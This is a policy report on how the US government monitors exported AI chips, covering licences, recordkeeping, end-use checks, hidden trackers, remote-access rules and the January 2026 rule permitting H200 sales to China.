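# Government monitoring of exported AI chips and revision of export rules from compliance data

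## What US chip export controls cover and where the government loses sight of a chip

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get a government's permission before sending certain goods abroad. Since October 2022, the United States has applied them to the most powerful chips for training and running artificial intelligence. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces controls on civilian goods with military uses, says the purpose is to restrict China's ability to obtain technologies that would modernise its military (BIS, 2023). American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, so the American rules matter more than any other country's.

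When a chip sale needs permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the seller must get it before the sale. The chip then works for years, may change owners more than once, and can be used remotely by customers in other countries. BIS usually knows a fair amount about the sale but much less about what happens afterwards. Inspections, seller reports, ownership checks and signals from the chips could all narrow that gap, and the findings could also help officials decide which rules to tighten and which to drop.

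### Licences, and why the rules apply abroad

An export licence is BIS's permission to export a set number of units of a certain item to a named buyer for a stated use. BIS draws its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and sets out who needs a licence in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the part of the EAR that defines their reach, an item is "subject to the EAR" if BIS has jurisdiction over it, but whether anyone needs a licence to ship it depends on its entry in the Commerce Control List, the destination, the buyer and the use. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090, and computers containing them under 4A090. In the summer of 2026, a 3A090 chip needed a licence to go to China and, in practice, generally did not need one to go to Malaysia, though BIS had jurisdiction over it in both places.

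US jurisdiction over a chip continues after it arrives abroad. Shipping it to another foreign country is a reexport. Changing its user or use within the same country is an in-country transfer, so a sale between two firms in Kuala Lumpur counts as one. Either can require a licence, as the first shipment can.

Many of these chips have never been in the United States. Nvidia's H200, an AI chip from 2024, is made in Taiwan, and BIS controls it through the "foreign-direct-product" rule for advanced computing. The rule covers a 3A090 chip made abroad if the chip is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant where an essential piece of equipment, even testing equipment, is itself the direct product of such technology. Advanced chip factories depend on American tools and chip designers depend on American software, so the H200 easily meets these conditions,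 and the rule applies wherever the chip is going.

Under a separate test, a foreign product with American parts generally falls under the EAR if controlled US content makes up more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent if it is going to one of a few embargoed countries. For some items BIS sets no minimum, so any amount of controlled US content is enough.

Several of these rules apply only when a seller has "knowledge" of a forbidden destination, user or use. The definition, which GW Thompson Law quotes, includes positive knowledge and "an awareness of a high probability" that the circumstance exists or will come about. NYU Compliance & Enforcement calls this awareness an equal alternative to actual knowledge, and distinguishes it from the wilfulness that prosecutors need for a criminal case. BIS may infer awareness if someone deliberately avoided finding out. How broadly the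 definition applies is open to argument. BIS concluded that a company called Unisol knew its sale of some cameras was illegal because another company had told it so, but GW Thompson Law asks whether a tip-off can be sufficient on its own when the recipient may never have read it. Chip cases raise the same difficulty, because BIS needs evidence of what a reseller knew at the time of the sale to penalise it under a knowledge-based rule, and later finding the chips in Shenzhen does not provide that evidence.

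### How the rules measure a chip

The EAR rate AI chips by total processing performance, or TPP. The technical notes to entry 3A090 give the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each of these operations multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and they make up most of a neural network's computation. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Manufacturers' data sheets normally include this doubling already. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result from the formula counts.

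The H200 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a rating of 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. This is more than three times 4,800, the main threshold for data-centre chips in 3A090. With 8-bit numbers, it performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second, and the rating is the same (1,979 × 8 = 15,832). Halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles the speed, so a manufacturer cannot get a lower rating by quoting a different format. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high, but these rely on skipping zeros in the data and do not count towards the rating.

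TPP can also be added across chips. The licensing instructions in force in August 2026, which CustomsMobile reproduces, told applicants to sum the TPP of every chip in an item and state the total. A server with eight H200s comes to 126,656. A November 2026 rule uses a threshold of 12,000,000, or roughly 95 such servers, for the computing power that a data centre may provide to certain customers without triggering a licence requirement. TPP is a crude measure because it ignores memory. The H200 has the same TPP as Nvidia's older H100, but its memory is considerably larger and faster, which makes it the better chip for many AI tasks.

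### The controls from 2022 to 2026

BIS introduced licence requirements for advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, on October 7, 2022. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) simplified the technical criteria and widened the controls. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up tiered licensing worldwide and added a control on the weights of certain AI models, the numbers that a model learns in training. BIS (2025) presented the rule as a way to spread the technology through "secure ecosystems". In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule but did not rescind it, and for eighteen months exporters could not be sure which parts still applied. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing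 Commodities* (2026), published on January 15, made it possible to sell the H200 and similar chips to China, a change that President Trump had announced the month before, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Another rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, it rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, restored earlier licence requirements, extended them to five more countries, and for the first time specifically controlled chips in data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

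### Where a chip goes and who holds the records

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who studies the chip trade at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Feldgoise said two features of the trade help smugglers. The chips are mostly made outside the United States, where American law enforcement has trouble detecting a diversion or stepping in. The designers also often do not sell directly to the chips' users, so a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller may each own the chips first.

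The US government's routine records are poorly suited to this trade. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) lists the main ones and the time each should take. A licence application takes about half an hour. A filing in the Automated Export System, the electronic declaration for goods leaving the United States, takes three minutes. Keeping records of a transaction for five years takes less than a minute, but those records stay with the company until somebody asks for them.

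Suppose an H200 leaves the factory in Taiwan in the summer of 2026. The manufacturer, or foundry, knows how many it has made. Under due-diligence measures published in January 2025, BIS presumes that any advanced logic chip a foundry or packaging company wants to ship is a 3A090 chip for data centres until someone shows otherwise (BIS, 2025). This presumption guards against designers who misdescribe their products, but it makes no difference for an H200, because nobody disputes its classification.

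A Taiwanese company builds the chip into a server, which a distributor in Singapore buys. The chip's move to the Taiwanese company is an in-country transfer, and the server's move to Singapore is a reexport. Neither crosses an American border, so neither produces a filing in the Automated Export System. Neither would normally have needed a licence at that date. The distributor sells the server to a reseller, which sells it to a data centre in Malaysia. The parties have invoices, shipping papers and perhaps a customer questionnaire, and customs officers in Singapore and Malaysia may have declarations. BIS has none of these records unless it has asked for them.

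If one of these sales had needed a licence, BIS would have a record of the buyer, the intended user, the quantity and the TPP. It could then send an officer to inspect before or after shipment, in what it calls an end-use check. But the record would show only what the applicant planned when applying.

At the end of the chain, the data centre rents out computing time, so no goods move. The operator knows a good deal about the customer. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, point out that cloud companies already meter usage for billing and could in principle cut a customer off in real time. The company can therefore trace rentals, which can make renting look easier to trace than shipping. In 2026, before the November rule, however, the operator in this example had no routine reason to tell BIS who the customer was.

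BIS fills some of the gaps by other means. Feldgoise lists trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' voluntary disclosures of their own violations, and end-use checks. Federal indictments and investigative journalism have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes. Nobody knows what share of the total that is, though one estimate is that more than 450,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025.

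Under the January 2026 rule, H200s for China must first pass through a testing laboratory in the United States so that the government can collect a 25 percent tariff. They are then exported from the United States with a licence file and an export declaration, so an H200 sold legally to China should leave a better American paper trail than the one that went to Malaysia. The November rule narrows the difference by requiring licences for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, but the seller must report their purchases.

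### Smuggling, foreign subsidiaries and remote access

People often group at least three different problems together as "chips getting to China," and the information needed to detect one may be useless for detecting the others.

Smuggling moves the chips themselves to a prohibited destination. For example, a reseller orders servers for a data centre in Malaysia, and someone ships them on to China. The buyer's corporate papers can be in order, so BIS needs to know where particular chips are, by serial number, and to check more than once, since a chip that was in place in March can be gone by June. Knowing the country is usually enough, but Tang and Tran warn that chips can also change hands after a lawful import into China. If a commercial buyer in Beijing passes its licensed H200s to a military institute in the same city, a signal that shows only the country will not change.

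Even when every chip sold to a foreign subsidiary is where the paperwork says it is, the government may not know who owns the buyer. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, and a listed company may own another company abroad under a different name. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule applying the list's restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed companies. It suspended the rule that November and has since extended the suspension until January 10, 2027. During the suspension, the restrictions on a listed company do not automatically apply to its subsidiaries, so part of this problem is a gap in the law that monitoring cannot close. Ownership still matters because other chip controls depend on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. To apply those controls, a seller or an official needs shareholder records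 and must trace ownership through shell companies, which knowing the chips' location does not help them do.

A company in China can use a chip over a network while the chip itself is in a permitted location and may have an unobjectionable owner. BIS (2026) said the November rule was meant to stop remote arrangements with data centres in third countries from getting round the limits on physical shipments. The rule requires a licence to use the chips to supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. Congress has been considering a more direct approach, the Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House of Representatives and would write cloud computing into ECRA itself. Either approach depends on knowing the customer's identity, its parent company and the amount of computing power involved.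 Customers can disguise these facts by renting through intermediaries or spreading a job over many small accounts. Some members of the working group behind Tang and Tran's memo thought that if a sensitive job could be split across about ten clusters, the monitoring threshold would have to be a tenth of the size of job that officials care about.

Buyers can also move between these routes. Tang and Tran expect that tighter rules on renting could push some companies back towards buying hardware, including on the grey market, and that easier access to chips could reduce demand for rented computing. A drop in smuggling cases might therefore mean that enforcement is working, or only that buyers have switched to renting.

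## The information powers the US government already has

Telling those two explanations apart would require records that companies hold, many of them outside the United States. BIS already has broad legal power to demand such records, but that power works best on people within reach of an American court. BIS has only about two dozen enforcement officials abroad to gather information on everyone else.

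### What the statute allows

Most of the power comes from two sections of ECRA. Section 1754 (50 U.S.C. § 4813) lists what the Secretary of Commerce may do to run the controls, and BIS exercises these powers on the Secretary's behalf. BIS may require a licence, attach conditions that bind both foreign and American parties, and later suspend or revoke the licence. It may also "require and obtain" from either group whatever information it needs to carry out the law. It may monitor shipments, require compliance measures, and require the identification of controlled items where feasible. The list ends with a catch-all that allows "any other action as is necessary" unless another law prohibits it.

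Read broadly, this wording lets BIS build a register of every advanced AI chip, with serial numbers and regular reports from whoever holds each chip. It does not limit BIS to collecting information at the time of sale. A company that objected would argue that Congress would not have authorized so large a scheme through a few general phrases.

Section 1761, the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* provision, lets BIS obtain books, records and "any other information" from any person subject to the law, and issue subpoenas for documents or testimony. BIS may investigate inside the United States and, so far as other applicable law allows, outside it. It may search, detain and seize controlled goods, inspect a buyer before granting a licence, and verify a shipment after it arrives. It may also set up companies as cover for undercover work. If somebody ignores a subpoena, a federal district court can order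 them to comply and punish a refusal as contempt. A witness cannot refuse by invoking the right against self-incrimination, but an individual who claims it is protected by the federal immunity statute. BIS must keep most of what it collects confidential, and must design reporting requirements to limit companies' costs as far as effective enforcement allows.

### What companies must keep and file

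A subpoena can produce only records that still exist. BIS's *Recordkeeping* rules, Part 762 of the EAR, require the parties to a transaction to keep contracts, correspondence, notes, financial records and most other papers about it for five years from the export, or from any later reexport, in-country transfer or diversion they know of. If a seller ships a server in the summer of 2026 and hears nothing more about it, the seller can discard the records in the summer of 2031, when the server may still be running. It must keep them longer if a government agency has asked for them, even informally. For exports from the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Retention of export information and the authority to require production of documents* sets the same five-year period for all parties' shipping documents.

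The recordkeeping rules mostly cover records that a company has "made or obtained" and seldom require it to create new ones. They list the serial numbers of exported firearms but not those of chips, so a company has to keep a chip's serial number only if it appears in some record of the deal. Warranty certificates are exempt, except those for certain firearms at foreign addresses, even though a warranty would be a decent clue to where a server ended up.

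A licence gives BIS far more control over what records companies must keep. As a condition of the licence, BIS could require the buyer to report serial numbers every quarter or admit inspectors, and it could reject the application if the buyer refuses. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single firm by sending an "is informed" letter, using its power under section 1754 to give individual notice. A letter works much faster than a rule but binds only the firm that receives it. Nvidia received such notice in April 2025 about the H20, a chip it had designed to stay under the limits for China. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 lists the H20 restriction among the agency's achievements but not among the year's rule changes.

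### How an end-use check works

BIS has to send an officer to see a chip in person, usually with the host government's agreement, because documents show only what someone wrote about it. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which concerned Russia and Belarus, traces the procedure from start to finish.

An export compliance specialist looks through shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments or buyers, and proposes a check. After approval, the specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and tries to get the invoice, shipping papers and licence from the exporter. An export control officer, normally one based at an American embassy or consulate, arranges the visit. At the site, the officer sees whether the goods are there and how the buyer is using them, then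 recommends one of three ratings:

- Favourable: the buyer is complying with the licence and the regulations.
- Unfavourable: there are signs of diversion, unauthorised use or another violation.
- Unverified: the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate or the officer could not find it.

A supervisor makes the final decision. After an unfavourable or unverified result, the specialist should put the company on an internal watch list, which flags its later licence applications for closer screening. An unfavourable result should also lead to a preliminary investigation, while an unverified one can put the company on BIS's public Unverified List. The procedure is weak for chips because a company that knows an officer is coming has time to borrow servers to show the officer.

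In fiscal year 2025, BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, only 54 of them before shipment. Export control officers did about 88 percent of the total. Twelve of these officers were overseas in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). At that staffing level, that would be an average of roughly 135 checks per officer over the year. These figures cover controlled goods of every kind, so they don't show how many AI chips were checked. Congress may get more detail, because a 2025 amendment to ECRA requires BIS to send it annual reports on end-use checks, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025).

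A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), covered China. In fiscal year 2024, BIS selected 174 of about 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a post-shipment check, or about one in ten thousand. That ratio probably overstates the problem, because the total appears to include ordinary goods that need no licence. The follow-up is more worrying. Of the 642 checks that BIS approved over five years, the auditors found 99 still open, including 23 that nobody had carried out. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, specialists had not put Chinese companies with bad results on the watch list. BIS managers learned of these problems from the auditors, partly because the case system cannot send reminders and someone has to open each file to see if it is overdue.

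The Russia audit found similar problems at the selection stage. One specialist searched shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. Most specialists did not mention using the official targeting guide, and one had never become familiar with it. They searched millions of records largely by hand, with spreadsheets, which a senior BIS official compared to looking for a needle in a haystack. For AI chips, the relevant shipments may not be in the records at all, since American export records leave out servers that never enter the United States. Matt Borman, a former senior BIS official whose remarks appear in Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official* (2025), said the agency could benefit from more information about controlled exports leaving third countries.

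BIS agrees that it is short of staff. Kessler (2026), the under secretary who runs the agency, told Congress in July 2026 that enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. The administration has asked Congress to raise the enforcement unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million, which would increase its positions from 299 to 669 and its officials overseas from 25 to 65. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025) reported that a congressional watchdog had counted 247 positions in the unit, so the number of positions, though not necessarily of staff, has already grown.

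Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote in a letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) that the Commerce Department as a whole had lost roughly 20 percent of its staff and that the average licence application took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. BIS instead compares the 62 days with 60 in 2024 and with the statutory benchmark of 90. The November 2026 rule will send BIS more applications.

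### Trackers hidden in shipments

In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in shipments of AI chips they thought likely to end up in China (Maritime Professional, *Uncle Sam is Watching*, 2025). Two people with direct knowledge said the authorities tracked only selected shipments under investigation, and five people in the server trade said they were aware of the trackers. In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers. According to the sources, BIS typically takes part, and Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI may also be involved. Reuters could not establish how often the authorities use trackers.

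The legal basis for installing trackers is only partly clear. One source said that agents sometimes get administrative approval and sometimes get a judge's warrant, and that a warrant makes the evidence easier to use in a criminal case. The manufacturer may know about the tracker and consent to it, or may not know at all. There is a precedent from 1985, when customs agents with a search warrant intercepted a Hughes Aircraft crate at a Houston airport and installed a tracker.

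Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* takes the stricter view that the government needs either a warrant or the company's consent. It relies on *United States v. Jones*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2012 that attaching a GPS device to a suspect's car and using it to follow the car was a search. The article goes further than the decision, which left open whether such a search can be reasonable without a warrant. The case also did not involve freight leaving the country, where customs officers have wider powers. ECRA's power to monitor shipments might cover some trackers too. It is unclear what authority the agencies rely on, because the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations declined to comment to Reuters and the Commerce Department did not respond.

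Smugglers already know to look for trackers. Two resellers in China told Reuters that they regularly inspected diverted servers for them, and an affidavit in an August 2025 prosecution quotes a message telling one defendant to search a batch of H200 servers carefully. Even an undetected tracker will mostly reveal the server's route, and is little help in establishing where a chip is two years later.

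### The Defense Production Act and the 2024 AI proposal

The powers described so far all depend on a link to export controls, but the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law meant to keep American industry able to supply the country's defence, does not. Its information clause, the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the President demand information and reports from "any person" as needed to administer the Act. The President has delegated this power to the Commerce Department, and BIS uses it to run mandatory surveys of industries.

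In September 2024, BIS proposed using it for regular reports on AI. Under the proposal in the Federal Register (2024), a company would have had to report if it was training an AI model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. The same went for acquiring or possessing a computing cluster with networking faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. At the H200's 16-bit speed, that peak corresponds to

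10^20 ÷ (989.5 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 chips,

or about half as many at 8 bits, since the proposal set no bit length. The threshold in the November 2026 remote-access rule comes to only about 760 H200s. BIS thought that at most 15 companies would exceed the 2024 thresholds.

Each of these companies would have notified BIS every quarter and then had 30 days to answer questions about its training plans, security and safety test results. The executive order behind the proposal also called for companies to report the location and total computing power of each cluster. Most export records stop at the sale, so this information about installed chips would have been unusual and useful. But the proposal applied only to American citizens and permanent residents, people in the United States, and organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches. It would not have covered a subsidiary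 incorporated in Malaysia, which is a separate company, or a data centre with no American owner.

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. BIS's power to conduct industrial surveys did not depend on the order, and under the statute it continues for two years even if the Act expires. BIS had already used this power for a mandatory survey of AI developers in January 2024, though the two industrial surveys it lists as begun in fiscal year 2025 are about munitions and chemicals for medicines. It could therefore probably survey American companies about their clusters abroad without a new law, but it would have to justify the survey as a study of the industrial base, and using the answers mainly to enforce export rules would invite a challenge.

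### Where these powers stop

The law does not always make clear who has to answer BIS. Section 1754 covers information from foreign persons in general, while the section 1761 power to inspect records covers persons "subject to" the law. The recordkeeping rules apply to anyone under American jurisdiction who takes part in a covered transaction, and to anyone in the world whom a provision of the EAR requires to keep records. These rules plainly cover a foreign company with a BIS licence. A Singapore reseller that bought a server when nobody needed a licence could argue that it fits neither description. BIS would reply that the server and its resale are subject to the EAR wherever the server goes.

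Even if BIS won that argument, it might not get the file. If a person in the United States refuses a request for records, BIS rules provide for a subpoena and then a petition in district court. A person abroad must also produce the records on request, but the rules provide no equivalent steps if they refuse. An American court has little power over a foreign company with no office, staff or assets in the country. If the company's American parent or affiliate controls the records, BIS can subpoena that parent or affiliate, although local law may still forbid handing them over.

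BIS does control the company's future supply. It can refuse licences, put the company on the Unverified List or the Entity List, or issue a temporary denial order that cuts off controlled goods. For a server manufacturer that depends on Nvidia chips, this is probably worse than contempt of court, but a shell company set up to buy one consignment has no future supply to lose. The threat also weakens if BIS seldom carries it out. According to the letter from the Senate Banking Committee in late July 2026, the last addition to the Entity List was on October 9, 2025.

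At home, the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995 restricts how BIS can collect information. Before an agency puts the same questions to ten or more people, it normally has to publish two notices, the first with 60 days for comment and the second with 30, and get approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The approval lasts up to three years. The government cannot penalise anyone for failing to fill in a form that lacks a valid OMB number. ECRA exempts BIS's rules from the usual notice and comment, but not from this Act, so BIS could bring a reporting rule into force immediately and then wait months before it could penalise anyone for not reporting.

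Agencies can sometimes avoid the delay. A subpoena in an investigation of a particular company needs no approval. An agency can also ask OMB for emergency clearance or use a form that OMB has already approved. BIS planned to use an already approved form for its 2024 AI proposal, which it expected to take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year.

### One server, record by record

In the earlier example, a Taiwanese company assembles an H200 server, a Singapore distributor sells it and a Malaysian data centre installs it. This time the data centre rents the server to a Chinese firm. All the sales were in the summer of 2026, when none of them needed a licence.

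| Record | Who holds it | Can BIS compel it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of the chips, serial numbers, technical support | Nvidia, in California | Yes, by subpoena and then court order |
| Number of chips made | Foundry in Taiwan | Yes for records the EAR require it to keep; its need for American tools gives BIS leverage |
| Which chips went into which server | Taiwanese assembler | Probably on request; a US court can help if the company has a US presence |
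| Resale invoices, customer questionnaires | Singapore distributor, then the reseller | Arguable, and hard to enforce |
| Payments in dollars | Any US bank that handled them | Yes, by subpoena |
| Customs declarations and permits | Governments of Singapore and Malaysia | No; BIS can only ask |
| Inventory of installed servers | Malaysian data centre | Arguable; an officer can ask to see them |
| Rental contract, customer's identity, usage logs | Malaysian data centre | Doubtful before November 2026; a stronger claim since, if the rental is large enough to need a licence |
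| What the firm used the server for | Chinese firm | Not in practice |

BIS can trace the server fairly reliably as far as Singapore, because Nvidia has to hand over its records and the assembler will want to stay on good terms with both Nvidia and BIS. After that, BIS depends on people it cannot easily compel. The reseller is the biggest weakness, because it may exist only for this deal and its invoice documents the link between Singapore and Malaysia.

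The two governments could supply some of the missing information. Malaysia began requiring permits in 2025 to ship AI chips of American origin, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). But the intercepted servers had been falsely declared as electric components, so a search of customs records for AI servers would have missed them. BIS can also consult some trade data and corporate records without compelling anyone to provide them. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, a report for the research group C4ADS, used Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records to trace likely routes for Nvidia chips into China.

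The rental is even harder, because until November 2026 BIS had a weak basis for treating usage logs as records of a controlled transaction, and an end-use check would have found nothing wrong.

### Which gaps need a new law

Solving several of these problems would take more staff and software. BIS can already subpoena Nvidia's serial numbers and support records and compare them with the assembler's. It can also carry out the checks it approves and close the files afterwards. Congress would have to provide the funding. *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that BIS is seeking $450 million and 1,077 positions for that fiscal year. More inspectors would be of limited use while specialists still pick inspection targets by hand from records that omit much of the chip trade.

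BIS could deal with the missing records through a new rule requiring sellers and resellers to write down the serial number of every 3A090 chip, and to declare reexports much as exporters declare shipments from the United States. Section 1754's powers over information and the identification of goods seem broad enough for both requirements, though OMB would have to approve the forms. Where a sale needs a licence, BIS can put these duties in the licence conditions. Since November 2026 it has been able to do so for many sales to Malaysia and Singapore.

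The case for legislation is strongest for rented computing, which BIS can regulate only indirectly unless Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act. A statute would also help if the government wants manufacturers to build location checks into the chips, because it is debatable whether "measures for compliance" covers such a requirement.

Congress can do little about the reseller in Singapore. It could spell out the duty to answer BIS and raise the penalty for refusing, but a company that is ready to disappear would ignore both. To get the reseller's records, BIS needs either Singapore's help or a promise from the buyer, obtained before the chips are delivered, to hand them over.

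## Sales permitted in exchange for data: trusted data centres and the H200 rule

BIS can get that promise when the buyer needs its permission. It then learns something about these buyers without requiring every chip owner to report.

BIS has permitted AI chip sales in exchange for data in two quite different settings. The Data Center Validated End User programme of October 2024 offered trusted data centres easier access to chips in return for regular reports. The H200 rule of January 2026 gives sellers a chance of a licence to export to China, where BIS trusts buyers much less. Under this rule, BIS collects almost all the information before the chips leave the United States.

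### Regular reports from trusted data centres

For years BIS had let a few approved companies in China and India, including Samsung at its memory chip factory in Xi'an, receive certain controlled goods without a licence for each shipment. In October 2024 it extended this arrangement to data centres in other countries. The rule (Federal Register, 2024) let a data centre join if it was in a country outside Group D:5 where AI chips needed a licence. Chips shipped to Malaysia generally needed no licence, so a data centre there had nothing to gain from joining.

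In its application, the data centre has to describe its owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, give the address of every site where it will use the chips, and explain any dealings with military organisations or companies on the Entity List. It also lists its current and potential customers, unless the law forbids it. It explains who can enter the building, who can log in, how it monitors activity and how much computing power each intended use requires. It must have a plan for keeping Chinese equipment out of its supply chain. Someone with authority to bind the company signs a statement agreeing to visits by American officials.

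The data centre's national government must also assure the Commerce and State Departments that the technology will be safe and secure. A committee of US agencies then decides, and BIS sets out the conditions in a letter. These might include a limit on the computing power the data centre may supply to countries of concern.

After approval, the data centre reports to BIS by January 15 and July 15 each year. Under the rule, the reports should cover, "as appropriate", its inventory of chips and other items, when each arrived and who received it, how the data centre is using its computing power, and who its customers are and what they use that power for. Companies that reexport chips to the data centre file their own half-yearly reports of quantities and values. BIS can compare the two sets of reports. If the reexporters report 5,000 chips delivered and the data centre reports 4,600, then 400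 chips are unaccounted for. BIS can also inspect the records on site.

In the earlier example of the server in Malaysia, reports like these would have given BIS the inventory, the Chinese customer's name and some account of what the customer was doing, without a subpoena. However, the data centre writes the reports itself, and may only be repeating what a customer said about its work. The rule also does not require serial numbers in the inventory, so an operator that had sold 400 chips could report them as still installed and show an inspector other chips in their place.

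The conditions also lapse if the chips stop needing a licence for that country. BIS could still review the old records, but it would no longer receive the half-yearly reports. Officials may overlook this loss of information when they relax a control.

BIS expected ten applications, but it is unclear whether any data centre used the programme. The Diffusion Rule followed three months later, and while its fate was uncertain, a data centre would have had good reason to wait before handing over its customer list.

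### What the H200 rule changed

Before January 15, 2026, BIS reviewed applications to send chips like the H200 to China under a presumption of denial, so an exporter could expect a refusal. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), BIS considers an application on its merits if the exporter supplies certifications and supporting evidence, though BIS can still refuse. The exporter can submit some of the certifications after applying, as long as BIS has them before the chips leave.

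The change covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. The presumption of denial still applies to reexports from other countries, to transfers within China, and to Chinese companies' data centres abroad. A Chinese buyer would therefore need a licence to pass its H200s to another Chinese company, and BIS would probably refuse to grant one.

BIS wrote that it will "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications, using whatever methods it thinks appropriate. These checks are more useful for some certifications than for others.

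### Checking the chip

A chip qualifies only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth, which TPP does not measure, is the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory, and it often limits how fast an AI model can produce text. The H200 qualifies easily, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, at roughly 20,900 and 6,000. Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-centre chips are too powerful to qualify. A chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, which stops manufacturers from designing new chips to fit just under the limits.

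The exporter reports these figures along with the chip's peak power consumption, the memory in its package and the speed of its connections to other chips. It must also explain any change in the specifications since the model's launch, so that it cannot sell an improved chip under an old name.

Before any shipment leaves, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chips' specifications. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the country, be free of control from China or other D:5 countries, and have no stake in the deal beyond its fee. It can test a representative sample of each batch instead of every chip. The laboratory picks the sample itself, so the seller cannot submit chips it has slowed down to pass the test. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and its clients then lose case-by-case review until they name another laboratory.

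The laboratory's test results are probably the most trustworthy information BIS gets under the rule, because the laboratory has no interest in the sale. But BIS needed them less than most of the other information, since the H200's performance is public knowledge and few people doubted it. The results are also of little use after delivery. They establish what kind of chip went to China, but the rule does not require the laboratory to record which individual chips went. That seems a missed opportunity, since every licensed shipment has to go through this testing in the United States, where recording the serial numbers would take little extra work.

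### Checking the quantities

The exporter also certifies that sales to China will not delay American customers' orders for any of its advanced chips, including models it cannot sell to China. It must also certify that making chips for China will not use factory capacity that would otherwise go to similar or better chips for American users. BIS can check for delays in the company's order books, but the claim about factory capacity is much harder to check because it concerns what a foundry in Taiwan would have made instead.

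The rule then caps sales to China at half of sales in the United States. In the explanation that accompanies the rule, BIS describes this as a share of the product shipped, while the regulation itself measures total TPP:

chips sent to China × TPP ≤ 0.5 × chips shipped to US customers × TPP

For a single model, TPP cancels out and the two versions set the same limit. The limits could differ if an exporter sends several models to China. The American total covers the period from the model's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers by that date, it could send up to 500,000 to China.

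To apply the cap, BIS needs cumulative sales figures for both countries, which it can check against Nvidia's accounts. The figures are good evidence of how much computing power China has bought lawfully, but they leave out smuggled chips and rented computing, and they do not show where any licensed chip went after delivery.

### Checking the buyer and its customers

BIS has the most trouble checking information about the buyer. The exporter has to confirm that the chips are not for military, weapons or military-intelligence use, and that no party to the sale is on the Entity List. It also describes the physical security at the buyer's site and passes on a description of the buyer's know-your-customer procedures, which identify the buyer's own customers. All of this shows what the buyer has promised, and BIS would need an inspection or a good informant to find out whether the buyer keeps to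 it.

The exporter must also list any intended remote users who are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent company is based there. For a cloud company in China, the list could include nearly every customer it expects to use the chips, which makes the list valuable to BIS but creates a privacy problem for those customers.

The list's weakness is that it covers only "intended" customers. A customer who signs up a month after delivery is not on it, and the rule sets no schedule for updating it. If the buyer rents out computing power, it must also agree not to give model weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the licence file, unless BIS permits it. It must also keep military users and listed companies from using those models remotely. These terms give the buyer a reason to make the original list as complete as it can.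 But model weights can be copied like any other file, and BIS has no obvious way to detect the copying.

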